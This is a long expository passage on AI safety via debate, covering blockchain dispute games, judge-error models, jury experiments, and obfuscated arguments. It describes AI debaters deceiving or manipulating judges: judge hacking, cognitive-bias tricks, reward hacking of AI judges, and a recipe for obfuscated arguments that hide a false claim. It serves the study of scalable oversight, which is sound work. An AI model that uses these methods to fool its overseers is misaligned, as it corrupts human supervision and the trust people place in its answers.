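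*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arbitrum's original dispute system, which started in 2020, handled a challenge. Daria defends a claim about the result of n instructions, and Charlie disputes it. Daria posts a fingerprint of the computer's state after n/2 instructions, Charlie picks a half to dispute, and they repeat this until one instruction is left. Daria must then prove that she has described this instruction correctly, and a program on Ethereum checks the proof. Alvarez and colleagues say the procedure is similar to that of Canetti and colleagues. The main additions are a chess clock for each side and allowances for attackers who temporarily block the other side's messages.

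Arbitrum says BoLD, the replacement, has run on its main networks since February 2025. Its *Overview of BoLD* describes narrowing a dispute in three stages, from a long stretch of history to one block of transactions, then to a range of 2²³ (about 8.4 million) instructions, and finally to a single instruction, which Ethereum executes.

### What the dispute systems assume

Much like the theorem, these systems guarantee that an honest participant can win against any opponent, but only under certain conditions. Alvarez and colleagues assume that Ethereum eventually processes every message correctly and that at least one honest party takes part. Arun and colleagues point out that if all the providers are dishonest, their referee will expose all but one of them and accept a wrong result from the last. The honest party must also be able to afford the deposits and fees, because a rich attacker may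 try to exhaust its funds by starting many disputes.

For a win to prove the answer true, the loser must also have been trying to win. In Arbitrum's original system, an attacker could post a false result under one name, support the correct result under many others, and have those others deliberately lose to the first as slowly as possible. Those losses didn't show that the correct result was wrong. The attack could delay a decision for a very long time, so Arbitrum let only a small group of known participants take part. Under BoLD, each party must commit to the whole history of the computation at the start. This leaves only one way to defend the correct result, so an honest party can take over from someone who abandons it. The theorem assumes optimal play, which rules out deliberate losing. Debate training has to discourage it through the zero-sum reward.

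Even a mechanical final check can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Nitro Security Assessment* (2022), an audit of Arbitrum's software, describes several mismatches between the program that checks the last instruction and the program that participants run to process transactions. For example, when an instruction jumped to another part of the code, the participants' program made sure the destination existed, but the checking program didn't. The auditors warned that an attacker might be able to use this to prove a false result and win.

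Optimism, a competing network, later found two bugs in its own dispute system. *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* explains that someone could have constructed a transaction so large that the data needed for the final check wouldn't fit into an Ethereum transaction. The check would have failed, and the wrong side could have won. Nobody exploited either bug, and Optimism fixed both. Its operators assume such bugs exist, so they watch for disputes that end wrongly and can cancel the result. Arbitrum similarly gives a Security Council two days to step in. These safeguards are possible because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the transactions and find the correct result.

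### When the judge sees only part of the world

In a computation, every step follows from the one before it, and if the result is false, at least one step must be false. Arguments about whether to interview Eve don't have this structure. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple model of a judge who must decide from a few facts.

In a feature debate, the world is a long list of *features*, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1, and depends on some of the features. The two debaters know everything. Each gives an answer, then they take turns revealing features, N each. The judge starts out knowing how likely each possible world is, and works out the expected answer given the features she has seen. The debater whose answer is closer to her estimate wins. Debaters can't usefully lie about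 a feature, because the judge can check one that the opponent disputes, but they can choose what to leave out. The judge treats the features she sees as if nobody had selected them.

The true answer wins if it depends on N features or fewer, because the honest player can then reveal all of them and nothing the opponent adds will matter. But if the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey construct three types of question on which debates go wrong.

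In an *unfair* question, one side needs more evidence than the other. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound, and the judge initially gives each bolt an even chance of being sound. All ten are sound, but each debater has only eight turns. The honest player reveals eight sound bolts, and the liar reveals nothing about the bolts. The judge still gives each of the last two an even chance, so she puts the probability that the bridge is safe at 1/4, and the liar wins by answering "unsafe".

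In an *unstable* debate, the judge can't settle on an answer until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of ten bolts are sound, she learns nothing about the answer from seeing nine of them, because the last one could still change it. If she starts out believing that sound bolts are rare, she is confident after each sound bolt that there won't be another, so she switches from one firm opinion to the opposite one every time.

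The third type involves *distracting evidence*. A debater raises a problem that sounds fatal but has a solution, as when Alice said the judge's passport wouldn't arrive in time for Bali. The other debater has to use a turn to explain the solution. If some objections take several turns to answer, a liar can keep raising them until the debate runs out of time.

Kovařík and Carey also find conditions under which debate does well long before the judge has seen everything. One is that the features are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each piece then adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", so both debaters do best by revealing their strongest evidence. Suppose the judge starts undecided, at 0, with evidence in favour worth 3, 2 and 1, and evidence against worth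 2 and 1. After two turns each, the judge's log-odds are (3 + 2) − (2 + 1) = 2, a probability of 88%. All the evidence together would give 3, or 95%. The error comes only from the weak evidence left over, and partly cancels out when both sides have some left.

Debate also does well if most features can't change the answer much. In one version, the first feature can change it by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. After each debater has taken N turns, the error is at most 1/2^⌊√N⌋, which is less than a thousandth when N is 100.

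The model also gives a way to detect failure without knowing the right answer. If the judge's final estimate changes by δ when the debaters speak in the opposite order, even perfect players may give an answer that is wrong by δ/2 or more. A large effect of speaking order is therefore a bad sign, but a debate can also fail when the order makes no difference, as in the bridge example.

These debaters can reveal only single features. They can't make claims about many features at once, an ability the prime-counting game depends on. This ability matters a lot for questions about whether a number is odd or even. If Alice could say "an odd number of the first eight bolts are sound", Bob could dispute it and make her split the claim, and three halvings would bring them to a single bolt. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims, which commit a debater to something the opponent can later test,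 are probably critical to the success of debate.

### How much does the judge have to read?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how much such claims can reduce what the judge has to read. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, in the question or in the debate, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The players again have unlimited computing power, and the debate can be as long as they like.

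The main technique is *cross-examination*. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer to a question, and each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate must have an output that doesn't follow from its inputs, because correct inputs and correct gates would have produced the correct answer. Bob points to one such gate. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and three more bits for its two inputs and its output. If an AND gate has inputs 1 and 0 and Alice has written 1 as its output, she loses. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

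The same technique works on the judge. Any fast program H that judges a debate is a computation, so Alice can write out everything H would do and Bob can point to a mistake. The judge then only has to check one step of H instead of running it. As a result, every problem in PSPACE needs only a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, with a technical extension that allows the judge a fixed set of notes for questions of each length. They also show that the judge can't manage with many fewer queries. With ℓ yes-or-no queries, there are at most 2^ℓ places she could read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, each of those bits must be among them, so ℓ has to be at least log₂ n.

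Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a limit of log₂ m + 3 queries, where m is the number of gates in the circuit that judges the debate. They conclude that a million-bit question takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is, which is somewhat too optimistic because 20 is just the base-2 logarithm of the question's length. Still, even if the circuit needed a trillion gates, the limit would be only 43.

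It's less clear what the number means for a human judge. Each query here looks up one bit, which the judge can't misread, but a person deciding whether Eve's reference is sincere can get it wrong. Cross-examination also requires everyone to know the judge's circuit, and no one knows such a circuit for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several of these gaps as open problems, including judges whose workings the debaters can't see, questions about human values, and debaters with limited computing power.

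### The final check has to be right

The proof of the theorem starts from a formula in which H already gives the right output at the end of every line of argument. For counting primes, H must be able to tell whether any number in the range is prime. For Arbitrum, the program on Ethereum must execute each instruction correctly, and in cross-examination, the judge must know what an AND gate does. Li and colleagues represent human judgment in the same way, as an *oracle* that answers yes or no to any small question the debaters ask. Their guarantees only cover agreement with that oracle, so they don't rule out mistakes by the oracle itself.

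Now suppose the judge of the prime-counting game is right about every number from 1 to 16 except 9, which she thinks is prime. If Alice says there are seven primes, the players go through the same splits as before, but this time she wins. If she says six, Bob disputes the upper half, then 9–12, then 9–10, and finally her claim that 9 isn't prime, and she loses. Optimal play with this judge leads to the answer seven every time, so running the debate again won't help. The judge is right about 15 of the 16 numbers, but the players choose which number she sees. The theorem therefore requires her to be right about every final check that a player can force.

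## Does a judge bring the oracle problem back?

A beginner who scores a game of Go can make a mistake, just as the judge of the prime-counting game did about the number 9. But anyone can apply the scoring rule again, and a careful recount settles the matter. If one judge decides that Eve deserves an interview and another disagrees, no rule makes either of them right, so their verdicts are only evidence about whether she deserves one.

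"Can Black win from here?" is a question about the tree of possible Go games, so two players who play out the position are exploring what the question is about. If the rules counted only stones and ignored enclosed points, some positions that Black can now win would become losses. "Is Eve honest?" is about Eve rather than the tree of possible arguments. If judges grew more suspicious of warm references, different arguments would win debates about her, but she would be as honest as before. This difference would matter even if debate judges were as careful as people who count Go boards.

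Write T(q) for the true answer to a yes-or-no question q, and V_J(q) for the value of the debate about q when J is the judge, meaning the answer that wins if both players play optimally. A debate between optimal players gives the right answer exactly when

V_J(q) = T(q).

For the Go question, V_J(q) and T(q) are equal by definition, as long as J can count the score. For problems in PSPACE, the theorem in the previous section guarantees that they are equal if J is right about every final check. For an open question, somebody has to show that they are equal, and the obvious way, comparing them, requires already knowing T(q). Stronger players don't help with this, because they bring the result of the debate closer to V_J(q) without changing the gap between V_J(q) and T(q).

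### How much of the problem returns?

David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton give a reason to think that a judge brings back the whole oracle problem. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they criticise training on human "prejudgement", where people rate what a system proposes without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. They argue that this caps performance because the system can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Their argument is broader than debate, but a debate judge also decides before anyone has acted on the answer. AlphaGo might never have played Move 37 if it had first needed to persuade a panel of professionals.

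Irving says in the Future of Life Institute interview that there won't be "magic in decision making". If a very smart person has a better answer to a question, he expects that person to be able to explain it somehow, so that nobody has to take it on faith. He concedes that the explanation may be hard to give and may be a rationalisation rather than the real reason. Much of the disagreement is about whether good answers nearly always have supporting arguments that people can follow in small steps, because debate can't reward answers that lack them.

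If debate can reduce a hard problem to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable, the oracle problem may shrink to the final checks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this reduction as the idea behind debate and similar methods. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, such as whether a "free functor" is unique given three statements that both players accept. The judge may be able to see whether the conclusion follows without knowing what a functor is.

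Irving's example in the interview is a debate between people about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP. If a debater gives a false definition of NP, the opponent can end the debate by pointing to Wikipedia. If a debater claims that a suitable quantum algorithm exists, the opponent can demand to see it, and the dispute may come down to algebra that the judge can give to a computer. Irving calls the end point a "ground fact" that the judge can look up or check.

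In both cases the final check uses an existing oracle. Some disputes about Eve end the same way, since a university can confirm her degree. Others depend on whether a former manager's faint praise was a warning, and there is nowhere to look that up. Irving and colleagues point out that two players can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

An intermediate view is that the answer depends on what kind of mistakes judges make. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, the players' ability becomes the practical limit, but they don't know whether people are above that threshold. They worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether it fits what you already believe rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the judge may reject premises that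 Bob needs to refute it, even though both players accept them. Their suggested remedies include training judges, giving better judges more weight, avoiding questions that people judge badly, and taking a majority vote.

The intermediate view seems the most plausible to me only in the sense that arithmetic supports it, as a simple example of voting shows.

### Twenty final checks

Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of getting each final check wrong, independently of the others. A liar can steer the debate to any of 20 checks, each of which the honest player would win if the judge got it right. The liar knows the judge well enough to find a mistake if there is one. The chance that the judge is right about all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the liar can win with probability 64% even though the judge is 95% accurate on average.

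If a panel of 11 judges replaces the single judge and decides by majority vote, the result depends almost entirely on how correlated their errors are.

| Panel | Checks the majority gets wrong | Chance that the liar can win |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 64% |
| 11 judges with independent errors | 0.0006% | 0.01% |
| 11 judges who share a fifth of their errors | 1% | 18% |
| 11 judges with identical errors | 5% | 64% |

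In the third row, all 11 judges are wrong about the same 1% of checks, and each is also wrong about another 4% at random. Voting removes almost all the random errors, but the liar's chance stays at 18% however many judges join the panel. The shared 1% is *systematic judge error*, which repetition or voting doesn't remove because judges make these mistakes predictably.

The honest player can steer the debate too, which this example leaves out. With a single judge again, the honest player might first choose one of ten lines of argument, each leading to its own 20 checks, and the liar would then choose one of that line's checks. The liar can win only if all ten lines contain a mistake. The probability of that is 0.64¹⁰, or about 1.2%. If another pair of choices like this replaces each check, the probability falls to about two in ten million.

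But if the judge is wrong about 10% of checks instead of 5%, the liar's chance is 27% after one pair of choices and 98% after two. In this example, longer debates favour the honest player when the error rate is below about 7% and the liar when it is above. This threshold is a simple version of the one Irving and colleagues have in mind, though the exact number depends on how many options each player has. If only one good argument supports the truth, the honest player has nothing to choose from. And if the judge distrusts a type of evidence that all ten lines need, all ten fail.

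### Mistakes that judges share

Language models that act as judges share many of their mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model. Three equally good judges with independent errors would have reached about 97%. A jury of models with different weaknesses might do better, but choosing its members would require knowing which questions each model gets wrong, which nobody knows in actual use.

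People also share weaknesses that debaters can exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used one of four tricks: anchoring the judge on early information, arguing at greater length, committing logical fallacies, or using jargon. The researchers assigned the tricks to the right side as often as to the wrong one. Each of 369 people then read one debate and judged which suspect was guilty.

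The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual tricks were similar, but too uncertain to show that any one of them works by itself. Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language models towards the side using the trick and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks selected to work, rather than of ordinary long-windedness or jargon. Training a debater to win would select for effective tricks in much the same way. Only one side in each debate used a trick, so the experiment doesn't show whether two equally manipulative debaters would cancel each other out.

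Voting can make a shift like this more damaging. Suppose each judge picks the right side 55% of the time, and a trick by the liar reduces this to 46.4%. If 101 judges decide independently, their majority vote would be right about 84% of the time without the trick and 23% of the time with it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, discuss a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata on this problem, which they call *judge hacking*. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the danger. They also consider it crucial that a jury is reliable on the worst claims an adversary can reach, not just on average. The example with 20 checks shows why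 average reliability is not enough.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of language models by instructing members to believe something false, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then having them judge debates about related claims. When the judges were copies of one model and most held the false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

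Discussion among the judges favoured correct answers in diverse panels but not in panels of similar judges. In seven-member panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Panels of three showed the same pattern less clearly. The diverse panels mixed both models and personas, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also assigned the debaters' claims, so the debaters couldn't search for the ones a jury was most likely to get wrong.

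A debate can go wrong even when the judge gets every final check right. Suppose Eve has three glowing references, and the judge correctly finds each of them genuine. If each one multiplies the odds that Eve is a good candidate by four, even odds become 64 to 1. But if all three referees were repeating the same manager's opinion, the references are worth little more than one, and the odds should be closer to 4 to 1. In their post *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They say debate may not work for these tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

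Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. This would help with a reference that Alice oversells. Bob would still have to raise the references' shared source as a separate point, and the judge would have to work out how much it matters. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

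### Recognising a digit from six pixels

*AI safety via debate* contains one experiment in which the researchers could examine the judge's mistakes in detail. The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Both players saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels the players chose to reveal.

The researchers first trained the judge to name a digit from six randomly chosen pixels of its pen stroke, or four in a second version, and then kept the judge fixed. Training it together with the players would have used the correct labels during the game, and debate is meant to work without them. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four.

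In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and then the player whose digit the judge scored higher won. The players chose each move by searching 10,000 simulated continuations rather than learning from experience. They had full access to the judge during the search, so they played close to optimally against it. For each image, the researchers ran the game for all nine possible lies and counted the liar as the winner if any lie succeeded.

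In another version, the liar didn't have to choose a lie in advance and won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong. The table shows how often the judge was right on its own and how often the honest player won, averaged over which player moved first.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie left open | Debate, lie stated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
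| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A weak judge does not bring back the whole oracle problem, since the results in the last column are better than those in the second. Debates with an open lie are the closest comparison with the judge alone, because in both cases the judge must rank the true digit above all nine others from the same pixels. In that comparison, debate adds 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. Stating the lie in advance adds even more, because the honest player can choose pixels that distinguish, say, a 4 from a 9 without having to rule out the other eight digits.

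Moving second was an advantage. With six pixels and a stated lie, the honest player won 87.4% of the time when moving first and 90.4% when moving second. The honest player did worst when moving first with four pixels and an open lie, winning only 51.0% of the time, barely more than the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

The judge's mistakes became rarer, and they also changed. With random pixels, the errors were scattered over many pairs of digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The players had found a systematic weakness in the judge, and repeating the game with the same judge wouldn't remove it.

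Irving and colleagues think the rules were probably to blame. An 8 has strokes in places where a 5 is blank, but the honest player could reveal only pixels with ink, and so couldn't show the judge a blank one. If they are right, the remedy was to let players reveal blank pixels, not to use a panel of better-trained judges. They could work this out because MNIST's correct labels showed them which verdicts were wrong, but nobody has such labels for candidates like Eve.

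### Letting a player overrule the judge

Irving returned to systematic errors in a 2025 post for UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Asking enough questions lets a debate tolerate random errors. But if people are predictably wrong about a question, the debate has to reach its conclusion without relying on their answer to it. Nobody knows which questions these are, so Irving assumes only that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, ε, and changes the rules to allow for that fraction of errors.

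In the new game, Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may change the judge's answers to any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. He can correct mistakes that support a false claim, but he can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up however Bob changes the answers within that limit.

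The judge who thinks 9 is prime is wrong about one of the 16 numbers, so suppose Bob can change one of her answers. Alice can no longer win by saying that there are seven primes up to 16, because Bob can correct the judge about 9. She can't win with the true count of six either, because the judge's own answers add up to seven. Bob can raise or lower that total by one, so the most precise claim Alice can defend is that there are between six and eight primes, which is true but vaguer than the false answer she could win with before.

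The protocol also depends on which questions ε is a fraction of. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those trained debaters put to them, which may be very different. The judge in the example is right about 94% of the numbers up to 16. But under the original rules, whenever Alice gives the true count, Bob steers the debate to 9, which the judge always gets wrong. Testing judges on ordinary questions can therefore be badly misleading. Developers can see which questions their debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

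Bob's set may also be far too large to list. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, near the start of the debate. Before each question goes to the judge, Cliff says whether Bob may overrule the answer, and is then reset so that he can't change his policy along the way. Asking Cliff about randomly sampled questions shows whether he stays within ε. Cliff would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

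A commenter asked how to measure ε for questions without known answers. One reply was that teams of experts with plenty of time can sometimes give better answers to compare with. Another was to raise ε until the system starts to fail at useful work, then reduce it a little. The person who suggested this conceded that it "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what is competitive rather than by what is safe.

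The commenter also pointed out that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions. If ε is larger than that fraction, Bob can overrule every check about Eve. Alice then can't prove anything about her, and the protocol would reject true claims about Eve as well as false ones. I think this is the more serious objection, because it would remain even if someone could measure ε exactly.

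### Training a model to imitate the judge

In most training debates, a model, M, stands in for the human judges, which adds another source of error. Optimal players now reach V_M(q), which may differ from V_J(q), which may in turn differ from the truth. Suppose people are wrong about 5% of final checks, and M independently disagrees with them about 2%. M is then wrong about 6.8% of checks, and a liar who can choose from 20 of them can win 76% of the time, compared with 64% against human judges.

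Developers can check M's judgments against people's, but as with ε, agreement on ordinary debates is weak evidence of agreement on debates between players who are looking for M's weaknesses. Developers would have to keep checking samples of the players' latest debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, describes hacking the judge as the default outcome with current models unless the rules restrict the players.

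The extra layer also creates the bootstrapping problem that Irving acknowledged in 2019, which is that M might have to reach human level first. Current language models follow arguments far better than those of 2019, so M's ability is less of an obstacle than it was, but it is harder to say whether M can be trusted.

Irving described a related difficulty to 80,000 Hours in 2026, when discussing AI companies' plans to have models help supervise their own training. A perfect superintelligent model could safely supervise all weaker models, but developers have to build the weaker ones first. Nobody knows whether each model can guide a slightly stronger one without errors building up. Christiano expects better graders to help only for the next few generations of models, according to the summary of his November 2026 interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*).

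### When human judgement helps define the answer

So far T(q) has been a fact that judges can get wrong, such as whether Eve can program. For questions of value, human judgement may be part of what makes an answer right. For example, whether the company should take a chance on a beginner depends partly on what the people running it care about.

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the target is roughly what a person would conclude after thinking very carefully for a very long time, with all the relevant nuances and counterarguments in view. Philosophers call a similar idea *reflective equilibrium*. Nobody can think for that long, so Irving wants debate both to define the target in practice and to train systems to reach it. If J* is the judge after all this reflection, then T(q) is J*'s answer, and J* has the same role as the counting rule in Go.

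The person who judges the debate isn't J*. Irving mentions an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that differed only in the name. Applicants with white-sounding names got significantly more calls than those with black-sounding names. An employer who rejects racial discrimination on reflection can still discriminate when reading résumés, so a verdict can be wrong by the judge's own standards. An opponent in a debate could point out the bias, as in Irving's earlier example of a candidate's name.

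Irving and colleagues admit that someone could reasonably expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because people may hold on to mistaken moral feelings despite arguments against them. They suggest testing debate on a subject where people's unaided answers are biased, and measuring whether the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three. There is little evidence so far. Carro and colleagues note that debate experiments rely mostly on questions with known answers, because researchers can't otherwise measure the judges' accuracy.

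Voting also counts preferences here rather than correcting errors. Suppose seven of 11 judges would take a chance on a beginner and four would prefer experience, and that no amount of reflection would change their minds. Then there are 11 versions of J*, and they disagree even though nobody has made a mistake. A majority vote would still decide whether Eve gets an interview.

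## What if the honest player cannot find the winning argument?

The honest player can lose a debate even if the judge is right about every final check, because the honest player still has to find the argument that exposes the lie. Similarly, if Black has a winning position in Go but doesn't find the only winning line, which is forty moves long, White wins, and a beginner who counts the board correctly will say so. The PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming both players have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues knew that real systems wouldn't play optimally. They hoped that players close to optimal would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead the judge, and admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument".

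### Physics debates between people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate in the second half of 2019 with people in all the roles. Two debaters who understood a physics problem stood in for advanced AI systems, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. A judge who found the problem confusing then had up to ten minutes to read the debate and pick a winner. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

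The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, not just somewhat more often than without a debate, because honesty was supposed to have a systematic advantage. The early debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Liars pretended not to understand awkward questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore introduced a stricter format, in which each round deals with one disputed claim from the round before, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

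The stricter format exposed another trick. In a problem about an iceberg with an air bubble, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change, or only the ice, whose displacement increases without making the water spill over. The liar could wait to see which claim the honest player attacked and choose the meaning that made that claim true.

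The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, which lets the honest player question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate went on to examine. If several copies give the same answer, the honest player knows what the statement means and which claim to attack. If they contradict each other, the honest player can show the judge the contradiction. Questioning copies commits the opponent to an answer, much as Alice committed herself in the earlier circuit example, but without writing down the output of every gate. Nobody can copy a human debater, so one substitute was to go back to an earlier round whenever an answer surprised the other side. For players with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

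### An error that neither player can find

Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Ignoring friction, they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed, implied that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find a mistake for the honest side to point out. Under the team's rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

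In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest player could often create this situation on purpose. They called the result an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing an error that neither player can locate.

Prime numbers give a simple example. If p is a prime other than 2, then dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime and must have smaller factors, but the calculation doesn't identify them as 7 and 13. Similar tests are quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but factoring such numbers can be practically impossible.

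Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest, is prime. Both players have run a test and know that it isn't. Alice makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and X.
2. RSA-2048 has no factor between X and its square root.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. Alice chooses X so that, as far as anyone can tell, the factor is equally likely to be on either side. Bob knows one of the claims is false, but he has to guess which. Alice then splits the range he picks in the same way. After about a thousand splits, a single number is left, and the judge correctly checks whether it divides RSA-2048. As in the prime-counting game, Bob has almost no chance of reaching the false claim by guessing.

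Bob shouldn't win just by pointing out that there must be an error somewhere, because Alice could say the same about his argument. Bob's case rests on the test and on a proof that the test works, and Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake she can't locate. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one player calls sound and the other calls flawed, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be fine. Accepting such objections would let a liar defeat any long, honest argument, but rejecting them would let obfuscated arguments win.

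Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular lie would succeed. Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking his proof, so failing to find a mistake in his proof is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. They are concerned because they could write obfuscated arguments for all the physics problems they were studying, and saw no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

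They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. Alice can defend each of the two claims with another pair, and so on. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

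The honest arguments about physics were also long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two of them and already had about 30 claims in each. They estimate that a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident about individual claims for the honest side to win, which is probably unrealistic.

This evidence shows that skilled people can write obfuscated arguments, but not how often such arguments would win. Barnes told a reader that the team hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes called it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for every claim, and that the honest debaters should have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

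Cross-examination doesn't help against an obfuscated argument because Alice doesn't need to evade questions. She will say what X is, and all her copies will give the same number. None of them knows where the factor is, so Bob can't learn it by questioning them. A reader suggested a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but pointed out that experts may distrust an argument simply because they have solved many similar problems, and can't easily justify that distrust to a layperson.

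Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the players have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the players can verify with that power. If a player can write out the whole argument, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read all of it. The original hope was that a short debate could replace an argument far too long to write out.

### Making the honest strategy affordable

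Training can only teach a model strategies it can carry out. If telling a lie takes a minute and refuting it takes a century, training will reward the lie, whatever optimal players would do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this problem with debates that an honest player can win with little more work than it takes to answer the question, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

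The table compares the requirements with those of the 2018 theorem for a task that takes T steps, where ℓ is the length of a question put to a person.

| | 2018 theorem | Doubly-efficient debate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest player | Unlimited computing power | About T log T steps |
| Dishonest player | Unlimited computing power | Unlimited computing power |
| Judge | Any polynomial-time program | About ℓ log T steps |
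| Questions put to people | Not counted separately | A fixed number, however large T is |

The model again treats human judgement as an oracle for yes-or-no questions. The players can consult it too, which represents an AI system predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's questions go to actual people and take up human time.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and gives instructions to find the relevant studies, exclude any with clear flaws, and combine the rest. Alice follows the instructions and writes out every step, including her predictions of how a person would judge each study. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if necessary, and the result decides the debate. The debate therefore needs the same amount of human judgement for ten studies as for ten thousand.

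People may disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so in another version Alice gives a probability. She might say that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. The number of judgments needed doesn't depend on T but grows with K², where K measures how much the final result can change when these probabilities change slightly. With the paper's constants, it comes to about 20 million even when K is 1, though constants in proofs like this are usually much larger than practice requires.

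Alice can't win this game with the lie about RSA-2048, because she would have to write down a check of every possible factor, and there are far more possible factors than atoms in the observable universe. If an argument is short enough for her to write out in full, Bob can check all of it with a similar amount of work.

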